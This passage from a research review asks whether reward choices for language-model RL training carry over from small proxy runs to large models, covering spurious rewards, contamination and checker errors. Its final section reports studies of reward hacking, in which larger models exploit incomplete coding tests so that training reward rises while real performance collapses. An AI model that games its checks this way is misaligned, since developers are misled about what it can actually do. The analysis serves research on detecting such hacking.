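| Llama, helpfulness | 5% | 95% | 20% |
| Llama, instruction following | 5% | 95% | 40% |
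| Qwen 2.5, instruction following | 5% | 90% | 60% |
| Llama, helpfulness | 10% | 100% | 70% |
| Llama, instruction following | 10% | 95% | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5, instruction following | 10% | 100% | 100% |

At a 5% tolerance the small runs clearly helped. At 10% they helped less, and in one setting an even split always worked.

Two further checks suggest that the widening sets of near-optimal shares don't explain all of the transfer. In the first, the team allowed every model size to lose the same number of points, and near-optimal shares still transferred better than the exact best share in three of four settings. In the fourth setting, Llama on math, only one share was near-optimal for the 8-billion-parameter model, and the best share was the same across model sizes. In the second check, also for Llama on math, the team measured the budget in GPU time instead of examples. The smallest model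 then had only one near-optimal share, which was also near-optimal at 3 and 8 billion parameters.

The result rests mainly on LoRA runs with one seed, though the general pattern held in a three-seed check on two tasks. The main analysis leaves out budgets below 5,000 examples, where the order of the shares was unstable. Some of the overlap may also come from tasks on which training barely helped, since every option is near-optimal when none improves the model much. For example, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved only from about 2.0 to 2.3 on the helpfulness score.

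### Why the two results are compatible

The same overlap calculation gives 0.75 for Li's scores under strict matching and a 10% tolerance. The near-optimal set is SFT, IPO, KTO and DPO at 1.5 billion parameters, and SimPO, DPO, IPO and KTO at 7 billion. Three of the four methods that are near-optimal at the smaller size therefore remain so at the larger one.

| Scoring of Li's five methods | Rank correlation | Regret (points) | Overlap at 5% | Overlap at 10% |
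|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict matching | −0.9 | 9.4 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Flexible extraction | −0.3 | 4.7 | 0 | 1 |

Under flexible extraction, the same experiment has a negative rank correlation, yet the near-optimal methods on the small and large models overlap perfectly at a 10% tolerance. Much of the apparent conflict between the two studies therefore comes from how much loss each measure allows. A 10% tolerance allows a loss of more than 8 points at 7 billion parameters, more than many developers would accept. At 5%, none of the methods that looked near-optimal on the small model were near-optimal on the large one.

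Another difference is that some candidates lie on a scale and others are separate options. With budget shares, as with learning rates and penalty weights, a team can choose a middle value that is safe if the best value shifts a little. It can't do that when choosing between SFT and SimPO, or between a test suite and a judge. We should therefore expect reward weights to transfer better than types of reward, but neither study tested this.

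The set of near-optimal choices can also shrink as the model grows. For example, removing the FP32 fix from ScaleRL made little difference on the smaller model but mattered on Scout.

### Three RL training sets at three sizes

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Beyond Reward Engineering*. They trained three Qwen3 models to answer questions about long documents and compared their own mix of eight datasets with two existing training sets. Each training set counts as a reward candidate because an RL environment includes its tasks, although these sets differ more in their tasks than in how they score answers. The outer metric was the average score on seven separate benchmarks.

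| RL training set | 4 billion | 8 billion | 30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before RL) | 53.4 | 49.9 | 61.8 |
| DocQA-RL-1.6K | 55.1 | 49.1 | 64.0 |
| KeyChain-15K | 58.0 | 52.1 | 64.6 |
| New mix | 60.6 | 53.1 | 68.2 |

The order was the same at every size, so choosing on the smallest model would have given zero regret on the largest. If the order at each size were random, both larger models would match the smallest one's order one time in 36.

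The gaps between the sets were less stable. The new mix led KeyChain-15K by 2.7 points at 4 billion parameters, 1.0 at 8 billion and 3.7 at 30 billion. KeyChain-15K led DocQA-RL-1.6K by about 3 points on the two smaller models but by only 0.5 on the largest. DocQA-RL-1.6K improved the 4- and 30-billion-parameter models but made the 8-billion-parameter one slightly worse.

Rankings on individual benchmarks also changed in ways the average doesn't show. The new mix scored best on all seven benchmarks with the 4-billion-parameter model and on six with the largest model. But the full order of the three sets stayed the same across all model sizes on only two benchmarks. On the others, the two existing sets usually swapped places. Results from the smallest model were therefore useful for predicting which set would score best, but not which would come second.

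This comparison also shows why a 10% tolerance is too loose for many reward choices. At 30 billion parameters, 90% of the best score is 61.4, and the model scored 61.8 before any RL, so skipping RL would count as near-optimal.

The three models differ in more than size. The 8-billion-parameter model comes from an earlier release and started with a lower score than the 4-billion one. The largest is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token, fewer than the smallest model. The ranking therefore held across changes in total parameters and architecture, but the experiment provides little evidence about whether it holds with more compute per token.

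Xu and colleagues may also have favored their own mix, especially on the largest model, because they kept only questions that the 30-billion-parameter model solved in some but not all of four attempts. Questions of that difficulty give GRPO more to learn from, and their mix had its largest lead on that model. The table gives one score for each combination of model and training set, so it doesn't show how much the smaller gaps would vary between training runs.

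The team compared two rewards directly, but only at 4 billion parameters and for 50 steps. The standard reward scored only the final answer, and in most datasets the score was the share of the reference answer's words that appeared in it. The alternative added a language model's judgment of whether the reasoning was coherent. The average benchmark score was 57.6 with the standard reward and 56.3 with the alternative. The team suggests that the judge was noisy because it had no reference evidence to check the reasoning against. A larger policy might produce reasoning that is easier or harder to judge, so the result may not carry over to 30 billion parameters.

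The choice of datasets for the mix also rests on 50-step runs of a 4-billion-parameter model. The full mix scored 57.6, compared with 57.5 without the datasets that require combining evidence from several places. A 0.1-point difference is no reason to expect the same order on a larger model.

### Rewards found by search

Automated searches compare many more rewards than a team would write by hand, so they could provide much better evidence on transfer. But the two searches described here each used the same model for the search and the final training.

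In *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design*, Cheng and colleagues used a language model with 0.5 billion parameters to write reward formulas. For math, each formula combines four checks: whether the answer is correct, whether it is in the required box, whether the solution has step markers, and whether the correct answer appears anywhere in the output. One formula from the search was

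reward = correct + 0.5 × boxed + 0.1 × (step markers + answer anywhere)

The system uses each policy's validation score to train the model that writes the reward formulas. The team searched with policies of 1.5 or 3 billion parameters, then trained a fresh policy of the same size with the chosen reward. The team lists searching on a small policy before training a large one as a way to save compute, but hasn't evaluated it.

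On household tasks in a simulated text environment, the search runs lasted 40 epochs (passes through the training data) and the final runs lasted 100. The rewards chosen by the search still worked in the longer training. But the team didn't give the rejected formulas a longer run, so it's unclear whether the ranking held.

The paper does report the same types of reward at two model sizes, in separate experiments with different training data.

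| Reward | 1.5 billion: GSM8K (%) | 3 billion: GSM8K (%) | 3 billion: MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 75.8 | 82.6 | 58.8 |
| Average of the four checks | 76.1 | 86.5 | 55.8 |
| Formula found by search | 79.2 | 87.0 | 60.2 |

The smaller policy was trained on GSM8K alone, and the larger one on GSM8K and the harder MATH problems. Each size also had its own search, so the bottom row compares the search method at two sizes, not a single formula. The order on GSM8K is the same at both sizes. On MATH, the average of the four checks drops to last place, even though the same policies were tested on both datasets. In this comparison, the ranking of rewards changed with the outer metric but not with model size.

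Noise would make it hard to test whether the formulas themselves transfer. In one search on the household tasks, the same formula scored 0.859 in the second round and 0.898 in the fourth. That difference is about half the range of all eight fourth-round scores, which ran from 0.824 to 0.898. In the first round, by contrast, several formulas scored zero or close to it because they failed to run or penalized success. Cheng and colleagues conclude that a single score separates failing rewards from working ones better than it ranks the working ones.

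In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026) had a language model write 50 reward functions for math. They tested each one in a 500-step LoRA run on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, adding it to three fixed rewards for correct answers and formatting. They then ranked the functions by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when answers are wrong or can't be found in the output.

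The three fixed rewards alone gave an F1 of 0.609. The best single addition raised it to 0.787, and the best combination of five reached 0.795. The five largest combinations were statistically indistinguishable, and three runs of the best one averaged 0.785. These scores are probably somewhat too high because the team selected rewards on the same GSM8K test set it used for the final results.

The scoring rule affected this result too. A combination of three additions solved 58.5% of the problems under strict formatting, significantly fewer than any of the larger combinations. Flexible extraction raised its score by 9.2 points to about 67.7%, while the best combination of five reached 67.3%. The apparent advantage of adding more rewards was largely better formatting, which a larger model might not need help with.

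The top-ranked single addition could stop working on a larger model. It gives 3 points for at least three lines of reasoning, 2 for two lines and 1 for one line, and doesn't check whether the reasoning is right. If a larger model always writes three or more lines, every rollout in a group gets the same 3 points, so the reward has no effect on training.

Bad rewards were much easier to identify. Three of the 50 gave an F1 below 0.2, which Ahmadi and colleagues attribute to large penalties that applied whether or not the answer was correct. When they combined five rewards at random, the selection included the worst of these three, and F1 fell to 0.047. They leave repeating the search on a stronger model to future work.

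| Study | What varied | Model sizes (billions of parameters) | Training runs per candidate | Did the order hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li | five offline methods | 1.5 and 7 | three at 1.5, in effect one at 7 | no |
| Wang and colleagues | share of budget for SFT | 1 to 14 | mostly one, three in a check | not reliably for the best share, usually for near-optimal ones |
| Xu and colleagues | three RL training sets | 4, 8 and 30 | one score each | yes, on the average |
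| Xu and colleagues | added reward for reasoning | 4 | one score each | not tested |
| Cheng and colleagues | searched reward formulas | 1.5 or 3 | usually one in the search, three or four for the final policy | not tested |
| Ahmadi and colleagues | 50 written rewards | 3 | one in the search, three for the best combination | not tested |

No published study seems to have trained both a small model and one with more than 30 billion parameters on the same set of rival rewards. Compute requirements alone don't explain why even comparisons across smaller differences in model size are missing. The search by Ahmadi and colleagues took about 40 hours on one consumer graphics card, and they estimate that the time grows roughly in proportion to model size. Repeating all 50 short runs on a model ten times as large would then take about 400 GPU-hours, less than two RL runs in *Context-Aware RL*, though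 it might need chips with more memory. Using three seeds per reward would raise the total to about 1,200 GPU-hours.

Such an experiment would cover only short runs, but would measure rank transfer far more precisely than the existing comparisons do. If the rankings at the two sizes were unrelated, the correlation between them would typically fall within about 0.14 of zero with 50 rewards, compared with 0.5 with five.

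## How does the starting model change which reward looks best?

The reward that looks best depends partly on what the starting model can already do. A model learns little from a pass/fail reward on tasks it almost never or almost always solves. Pretraining also matters. Random rewards raised one Qwen model's math score by 21 points but usually failed to help Llama and OLMo models, so a team that tested rewards only on that Qwen model could have concluded that almost any reward works.

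### When a group contains a signal

With a pass/fail reward, GRPO learns nothing from a group of rollouts that all pass or all fail. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in automatic reward checks, note that such groups are common even with a correct checker. If the policy solves a task with pass rate p and the program samples G independent rollouts, all of them pass with probability p^G and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G. The group is mixed, and so gives a learning signal, with probability

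P(signal) = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

The size of the signal also depends on p. If the algorithm doesn't divide by the standard deviation, each of the k successful rollouts has an advantage of 1 − k/G, so their advantages total k(1 − k/G). The expected total is (G − 1)p(1 − p). For G = 16, the two formulas give these values.

| Pass rate | Chance of a mixed group | Average total advantage of successes |
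|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 0.015 |
| 0.01 | 15% | 0.15 |
| 0.3 | 99.7% | 3.15 |
| 0.5 | over 99.9% | 3.75 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 1.35 |
| 0.98 | 28% | 0.29 |

A task with a pass rate of 0.3 produces groups containing both passes and failures about 7 times as often as a task with a pass rate of 0.01, but its average signal is 21 times as large.

Batch size matters for very hard tasks. If every task had a pass rate of 0.001, Xiaomi's run, with 1,568 prompts per step, would average about 25 mixed groups per step, while the standard setup of Khatri and colleagues, with 48 prompts, would average fewer than one. A proxy run with small batches could therefore make little progress in an environment where the target run would learn.

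### Does partial credit help weak models more?

The formula predicts that the best-looking reward depends on the starting model. Suppose each task has two parts. A partial-credit reward gives half a point for each correct part, and a pass/fail reward gives one point only when both are correct. A weak model that gets each part right 10% of the time, independently, gets both right 1% of the time. With 16 rollouts per group, it gets a signal in 15% of groups under pass/fail and 97% under partial credit. A stronger model that gets each part right 55% of the time already gets a signal in nearly every group under pass/fail. For a model that gets each part right 99% of the time, both rewards give a signal in about 28% of groups, because nearly all its failures earn the same half point. A more frequent signal isn't always better, because partial credit also reinforces rollouts that get only the easier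 part right.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) supports the prediction for weak models. In a controlled sequence-generation task, RL could produce behavior almost absent from the base model if the reward was dense and accurate enough. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on physics problems with a reward for correct final answers. The model's solve rate on a problem rose only after it had sampled a correct answer to that problem, as the formula implies.

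But a pass/fail reward can work from a very low starting point. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, took a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model from the end of its main pretraining phase and trained it with RL on synthetic arithmetic problems. Its accuracy was 2.5% before RL, and pass/fail rewards for correct answers raised it by 79.5 points on average. In the chess experiments of *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pass/fail RL on hard puzzles led the model to play correct moves that it had almost never played before, although it also reinforced some wrong ones.

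If every problem has a 2.5% pass rate, a third of 16-rollout groups contain both passes and failures, and the training signal grows as the policy improves. Partial credit may therefore mainly help a weak model start learning faster, as in the successive-halving example.

### Can the best environment change with the model?

Under the formula, the ranking of two environments can also reverse between models. In this invented example, the small model gets more signal from the easy environment, while the large model gets more from the hard one.

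| Environment | Small model's pass rate | Small model's mixed groups | Large model's pass rate | Large model's mixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.3 | 99.7% | 0.98 | 28% |
| Hard | 0.01 | 15% | 0.3 | 99.7% |

Mao and colleagues provide some evidence for this by applying RL at different points in pretraining. When RL started after 462 billion tokens, their OLMo-2 model reached 97.5% on lookup questions about invented facts but only 8.5% on arithmetic, though both tasks rewarded correct answers. Guessing gives 25% on the lookup questions, enough for 99% of groups of sampled answers to include both correct and incorrect ones. After 3,896 billion tokens, the model could also learn a great deal from the arithmetic problems. The experiment varied the tasks and the amount of pretraining but not the model's size. Xu and colleagues did vary the size, and their three training sets kept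 the same order, so changing the size doesn't always reverse a ranking.

Training on easy tasks can also improve results on harder ones. *Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues, 2025) found that RL on grade-school problems improved results on harder math benchmarks. The share of mixed groups measures how much a policy can learn from an environment's own tasks, but not how much that training helps with other tasks a developer may care about.

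### Running out of tokens

A low pass rate may reflect a token limit instead of a lack of ability. An unfinished rollout usually earns nothing, so

pass rate = share of rollouts that finish × share of finished rollouts that are correct

Yang compared 20 released RL models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with the reasoning models they started from. The training recipes differed, but all rewarded correct final answers, so this was not a comparison of rewards. Four of the recipes started from models that often hit the token limit used in training. On physics problems at that limit, these four gained 7.8 points on average from finishing more often and 0.2 from being correct more often once finished. The other sixteen gained 0.2 and 3.2 points. (The 0.2 for the first group is probably too low, because the problems a model newly finishes tend to be harder. It rises to 2.1 when Yang counts only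 problems that both models finish.)

A reward that encourages short answers could look best on a small model that often runs out of tokens before finishing its answers, but add little on a larger model that already finishes them.

Yang also looked for problems that RL had made newly solvable, counting only those where the starting model had finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong. After subtracting the reverse cases, such problems added at most 2.1 points on any of four test sets. Even QuestA and KnowRL, two recipes that supply the model with knowledge its solutions lack, added at most 1.8 points. Only two of the 20 models had more than 7 billion parameters, too few to show whether RL makes more problems newly solvable for larger models.

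### Random rewards that seemed to work

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested five rewards on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using the same algorithm and training problems each time. The outer metric was accuracy on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 math problems.

| Reward | What earned 1 point | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | matching the reference answer | 29.1 |
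| Majority vote | matching the most common of 64 answers sampled before RL | 27.1 |
| Incorrect label | matching a majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | a coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | writing something in an answer box | 13.8 |

A team using this model for proxy runs would conclude that rewarding wrong answers works almost as well as rewarding correct ones and much better than rewarding the right format.

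The researchers then trained six Llama and OLMo models with the same rewards. Random and incorrect rewards nearly always left these models' performance about the same or made it worse. The two OLMo models improved substantially only with correct rewards. Models from the same family generally responded similarly, which supports choosing a proxy model from the target's family.

Model size still mattered within a family. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B needed more than 100 steps to benefit from random rewards, while the 7-billion-parameter version improved significantly within 50. The smaller model gained only 4.9 points on another benchmark, AMC.

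The choice of outer metric also mattered. On AIME 2025, a math competition whose problems were written after the models' knowledge cutoff, correct rewards had a clear advantage for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while the other rewards changed its score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

### Clipping, contamination or model strength?

Random rewards should not push the policy in any particular direction, because every output's average advantage is zero. Researchers have proposed three main explanations for the gains.

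In a revised version from February 2026, Shao and colleagues point to clipping, which limits how far an update can change a token's probability. With a clip ratio of 0.2, a token's probability can rise by 0.1 before reaching the limit if it starts at 0.5, but by only 0.002 if it starts at 0.01. Random updates might therefore strengthen habits the model already has. One useful habit of Qwen2.5-Math is writing solutions as Python code without running it. The share of answers that did so rose from 65% to over 90% during training with spurious rewards.

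Before RL, answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time and those without it 28.0%. If those accuracies had stayed the same, raising the share of answers with code from 65% to 90% would have added about 8 points, and a complete switch to code 11.5. The switch to code therefore can't explain the whole 21.4-point gain. Accuracy must also have improved among answers with code, those without it, or both.

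Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, instead blame contamination, meaning the benchmark problems had appeared in the pretraining text. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and counted how often a model reproduced the rest word for word.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Llama3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0 |
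| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The team then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorized and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved the model's accuracy, rewarding answers at random made training unstable without reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly lowered accuracy.

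Wu and colleagues also found that the official chat template made the base model perform much worse, so part of the original gain came from RL recovering some of that loss. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu also question the starting scores in several RL papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, after comparing them with official and standardized results.

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for memorization inside the network. After training with spurious rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B assigned higher probabilities to MATH-500 answers but lower ones to the text of the problems. The team traced the retrieval of memorized answers to a few middle layers, and could raise or lower the gains on contaminated benchmarks by scaling particular neurons in those layers. Llama and OLMo models didn't show this pattern, but the newer Qwen3-8B had signs of the same contamination, so switching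 to a newer Qwen model doesn't remove the problem.

The third explanation is that stronger models benefit more from random rewards. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards and found that it often improved without clipping, whereas clipping could make it worse. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. A Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs also gained from random rewards, while the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not. These results are good evidence against clipping as the main cause, but weaker evidence against contamination, because they report that both the base model and the teacher of that Llama model show contamination on MATH-500.

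Chen and colleagues explain the effect of the starting model's strength by calculating how much advantage correct rollouts lose when rewards are random. If k of the G rollouts are correct, the expected loss is k(G − k)/G, which shrinks as accuracy rises above one half. But this equals the total advantage that correct rollouts would receive under a correct reward, so random rewards leave none of it on average. The formula helps explain why strong models train more smoothly, but not why they should improve. It also gives the same small loss for a model that is nearly always wrong as for one that is nearly always right.

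### The same rollouts, two learners

Mao and colleagues separated the effect of rollout quality from the effect of the model being trained. They used two OLMo-2 checkpoints, one from the end of main pretraining and one from 5 billion tokens into mid-training, a later phase with more curated and task-focused text. Each checkpoint generated a set of arithmetic solutions, to which the researchers assigned random rewards. They then trained both checkpoints on both sets, with 16 runs per combination.

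| Source of rollouts | Average gain of earlier checkpoint (points) | Average gain of later checkpoint (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| Later checkpoint | 2.9 | 13.7 |

Within each row, the two learners trained on the same rollouts and rewards, so the same number of wrong answers earned a reward by chance. The later checkpoint still gained more. Rollout quality mattered too, because both learners gained more from the later checkpoint's rollouts.

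The problems were synthetic, so memorized benchmark answers can't explain all of the gains. But the gains varied widely across runs and checkpoints. With newly generated rollouts, four of the later checkpoint's eight runs reached 59% to 77.5%, and these accounted for most of its average gain of 26.8 points. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, average gains ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 at only three, a pattern that greater model strength alone would not produce.

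The prompt also affected the gains from random rewards. In another experiment, the team replaced the math problems with random tokens and again assigned random rewards. When the prompt kept its instruction to solve a math problem, the best run's score on real held-out problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* found that random rewards on a broad range of prompts severely damaged performance. Training with random rewards probably sometimes strengthens useful behavior from pretraining, and memorized answers probably inflate the gains on older benchmarks.

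### Imperfect checkers

Model families also differ in how well they tolerate checker errors. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards flipped for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped. A team using the Qwen model could conclude that a more accurate checker wasn't worth the compute, although some of that model's resilience may come from contamination.

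The starting pass rate also affects how reliable a checker's rewards are. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. If a policy's pass rate is 1%, the checker rewards about 6% of rollouts, and only 17% of those are correct. If the pass rate is 30%, 90% of the rewarded rollouts are correct. The same checker could look useless in a small proxy run and adequate in the target run. A policy may also learn to produce the wrong answers that a checker accepts, and model families differ in this too.

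### What pretraining leaves behind

To control pretraining, Zhao and colleagues trained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch on the same mix of text, which included math solutions written as code and others written in ordinary language. They then trained both models with RL on grade-school math problems, using the same pass/fail reward. The smaller model soon wrote almost all its solutions in one simple code format, while the larger one shifted toward ordinary language.

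The experiment shows that two model sizes can respond differently to the same reward even with identical pretraining data. A small reward for code could speed up the smaller model and hold back the larger one, though the experiment didn't test this.

Changing the pretraining data can have a similar effect without changing the model's size. When the pretraining mix contained four copies of a second set of code solutions, the 150-million-parameter model converged on the simple format during RL. With eight copies, it converged on the second format and ended with lower accuracy. The two versions had used the formats in similar proportions before RL, so their starting outputs would not have revealed the difference.

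Pretraining loss may be a better guide. The chess project trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters and ran RL on 36 combinations of pretraining and RL compute. For a given amount of RL compute, pretraining loss was a good predictor of the score after RL. Similarly, a 1-billion-parameter model trained on math text reached higher scores and improved faster after longer pretraining. These experiments kept the reward fixed, so they don't show whether pretraining loss can predict which reward would suit a model.

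A model's accuracy before RL can be a poor predictor of its accuracy afterward. Mao and colleagues found two OLMo checkpoints that both scored 3.5% on arithmetic before RL. With the same rewards for correct answers, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other 55%.

### What a proxy model must share with its target

The distribution of pass rates across tasks is the most important thing to match, because different distributions can have the same average. If a policy has a 3.5% chance of solving each task, 43% of its 16-rollout groups contain both successes and failures, but no groups do if it always solves 3.5% of the tasks and never solves the rest.

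Measuring these rates on the target model takes little compute. Sampling 16 rollouts on each of 500 tasks, with 50 billion active parameters and 30,000 tokens per rollout, takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. At 10% utilization that is 67 GPU-hours, less than 0.1% of a 100,000-GPU-hour run.

A proxy run with a smaller model usually can't match both the target run's tasks and its pass rates. The smaller model will fail more often on the same tasks, but if the team switches to easier ones to match the pass rates, it no longer tests the environments it plans to use. Easier tasks of the same type are probably better for comparing pass/fail rewards with partial credit, since that comparison depends heavily on pass rates. To choose between environments, the team needs the real tasks and should at least check how many mixed groups (those with both passes and failures) each environment gives the target model.

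The proxy should also come from the same model family as the target, with similar pretraining data and the same training stages before RL. The two models should finish about the same share of their rollouts within the token limit. Even then, the results of Zhao and colleagues suggest checking whether the models' solutions change in the same way during RL.

The outer metric should use problems that neither model could have seen in pretraining. A random reward is also a useful control. In the staged search with 64 rewards, three runs with random rewards would add 3,000 GPU-hours to the 192,000 for screening. If random rewards produced most of the gain from correct ones, as they did for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, the team would know that this model and benchmark together were a poor way to rank rewards.

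## Can a reward look sound in a small run and be exploited in a large one?

A flaw in a reward does no harm until the policy produces outputs that exploit it and training lasts long enough to reinforce them. A small model may never produce such outputs, and a short run may end before they are reinforced. In one coding experiment, a model with 14 billion parameters improved for about 100 steps, so the reward would have looked sound in a run that stopped there. With further training, the model lost three-quarters of its score on the intended task while its training reward rose.

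### How an exploit takes over a run

Suppose a checker accepts correct answers and also one kind of wrong answer. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) explains that the expected reward is then the share of correct answers plus the share of accepted wrong ones. The expected reward can therefore rise while the share of correct answers falls.

An exploit earns the same reward as a correct solution, but it may succeed far more often. If the exploit works on every task, a rollout that tries it always earns 1, while an honest attempt earns the model's pass rate, p, on average. RL therefore favors the exploit most on hard tasks, because the difference, 1 − p, is 0.7 for tasks the model solves 30% of the time and 0.1 for tasks it solves 90% of the time.

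RL can't reinforce an exploit until a rollout has used it. If a policy uses one in 1 of every 100,000 rollouts, the standard setup of Khatri and colleagues, with 768 rollouts per step, would produce it about once every 130 steps. Xiaomi's run, with 25,088 rollouts per step, would produce it about once every four steps. An exploit can therefore appear in fewer steps in a target run just because the batches are larger.

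The early growth is also easy to miss. If the odds of using the exploit start at 1 to 1,000 and double every ten steps, only 3% of rollouts use it after 50 steps, but half do after 100.

### A flawed reward that wins every proxy run

In this invented example, a team compares two rewards for coding. The partial-credit reward is the share of tests a program passes in a short suite, which accepts some wrong programs. The strict reward is 1 if the program passes a complete suite and 0 otherwise. The outer metric is the pass rate (%) on separate problems with complete tests.

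| Run | Partial-credit reward | Strict reward |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, 100 steps | 30 | 26 |
| Small model, 400 steps | 41 | 39 |
| Large model, 100 steps | 52 | 47 |
| Large model, 400 steps (target) | 15 | 60 |

The partial-credit reward wins all three proxy runs because it gives the policy more to learn from. Only a large model trained for a long time exploits the reward's flaw, so neither a longer run on the small model nor a short run on the large one reveals it. The selection regret is 45 points.

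### Sudden drops as policies grow

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) were the first to study this effect systematically, in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They paired nine imperfect rewards with the true rewards they were meant to stand for, in simulations of traffic, COVID policy and blood-sugar control and in an Atari game. They trained policies on the imperfect rewards, varying the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

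On five of the nine pairs, the true reward fell as policies got larger, and on four of those it fell suddenly at a certain size. In one traffic simulation, the policy controlled cars merging onto a highway. The aim was to shorten commutes, but the reward measured average speed. Small policies learned to merge smoothly, but larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp, which kept highway traffic fast and left the passengers on the ramp stuck.

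Longer training could have a similar effect. In the Atari game, both the imperfect reward and the true reward rose at first, but the true reward fell as training continued.

Pan and colleagues found that the two rewards were usually strongly positively correlated across rollouts, even for policies that were exploiting the reward they were trained on. A team could therefore check that a reward agrees with the outer metric on a small model's rollouts and still choose a bad one.

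Larger policies did not always do worse. On another Atari reward, which favored surviving while shooting as little as possible, they flew better and scored more points in the game. The policies were small control networks, one with a hidden layer of four units, so the sizes at which their behavior changed can't be used to predict the size at which a language model's would. A language model may also have learned about an exploit during pretraining, before RL begins.

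### A coding reward with incomplete tests

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, found a similar pattern in language models. They trained models on programming-contest problems and rewarded them for the share of tests they passed in an incomplete test program with three known weaknesses. They measured the intended score with a complete test program, which they did not use in training. They counted a rollout as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the incomplete tests and below 0.1 on the complete ones.

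At the end of training, the hack rate was 0.08 for a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, 0.48 at 7 billion and 0.65 at 14 billion. A team using the smallest model for its proxy runs would have seen little wrong with the reward. The paper also lists a 32-billion-parameter model among those trained, but its text gives no hack rate for it, so it's unclear whether the rate continues to rise.

Beigi and colleagues describe the result as a threshold, but three model sizes are too few to show where one lies. All the models also had the same training budget, so the smallest may have been slower to find the weaknesses rather than unable to find them. It would take a longer run to determine which.

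The 14-billion-parameter run shows the effect of run length more clearly. Its intended score peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12, while the training reward reached 0.86. Sustained hacking, defined as a hack rate of at least 0.25 at two consecutive evaluations, began near step 164. Between steps 100 and 164, more of the model's programs passed the incomplete tests but only some of the complete ones. An outer metric with complete tests would therefore have shown the decline before hacking became common, but only if the run had continued past step 100.

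How soon a model starts hacking also depends on the starting checkpoint. When the team switched a model that was already hacking to the complete tests, its hack rate fell from 0.40 to 0.03. After 80 steps, the team restored the incomplete tests, and the hack rate returned to 0.25 in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps when training started from the original model. A target run that starts from a model already trained on flawed environments could therefore begin hacking much sooner than a proxy run that starts from a model without that training.

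### How early can a team see it coming?

Beigi and colleagues also built a measure meant to give a warning before hacking becomes common. They show the model a fixed set of wrong programs that the incomplete tests accept, and ask three questions about each: whether it solves the problem, whether a limited test program would accept it, and what would explain any mismatch. Two other language models grade each answer from 0 to 5. The warning score is the share of programs for which all three answers score at least 4.

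In the 14-billion-parameter run, the abilities appeared in this order.

| Step (approximate) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 | The model begins to judge whether programs are correct |
| 47 | It begins to predict which programs the tests will accept |
| 100 | The intended score peaks |
| 103 | It begins to explain why the tests accept wrong programs |
| 124 | The warning score passes 0.35 |
| 164 | Sustained hacking begins |

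The warning score predicted later hacking better than the current hack rate alone did. Beigi and colleagues took 200 checkpoints from before sustained hacking began, grouped them by warning score and current hack rate, and looked at the hack rate 20 steps later.

| Warning score | Later hack rate if now below 5% | Later hack rate if now 15–30% |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Middle | 0.18 | 0.48 |
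| High | 0.37 | 0.63 |

So a checkpoint that hardly hacked but had a high score was likely, 20 steps later, to hack more than one that was already hacking but had a low score. But checkpoints from the same run resemble each other, so 200 of them provide less evidence than 200 separate runs would.

The warning would have come too late for a proxy run that stopped at step 100. By then the model could judge programs and anticipate the tests, but good programmers ordinarily have these skills too. Computing the score also requires examples of the exploit, so it can't reveal a flaw that nobody has noticed. The score stayed near 0.73 even when training on the complete tests held hacking at 0.03, so a high score doesn't always mean that hacking is close.

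The size comparison is also in doubt because the two models may differ in instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. Beigi and colleagues say they compared instruction-tuned models, but the score they give for the 7-billion-parameter model, 0.62, is the same as their score for the base version. The instruction-tuned version scored 0.74. The 14-billion-parameter model was instruction-tuned, so if the 7-billion-parameter model was not, tuning could explain part of the rise in hacking from 0.48 to 0.65.

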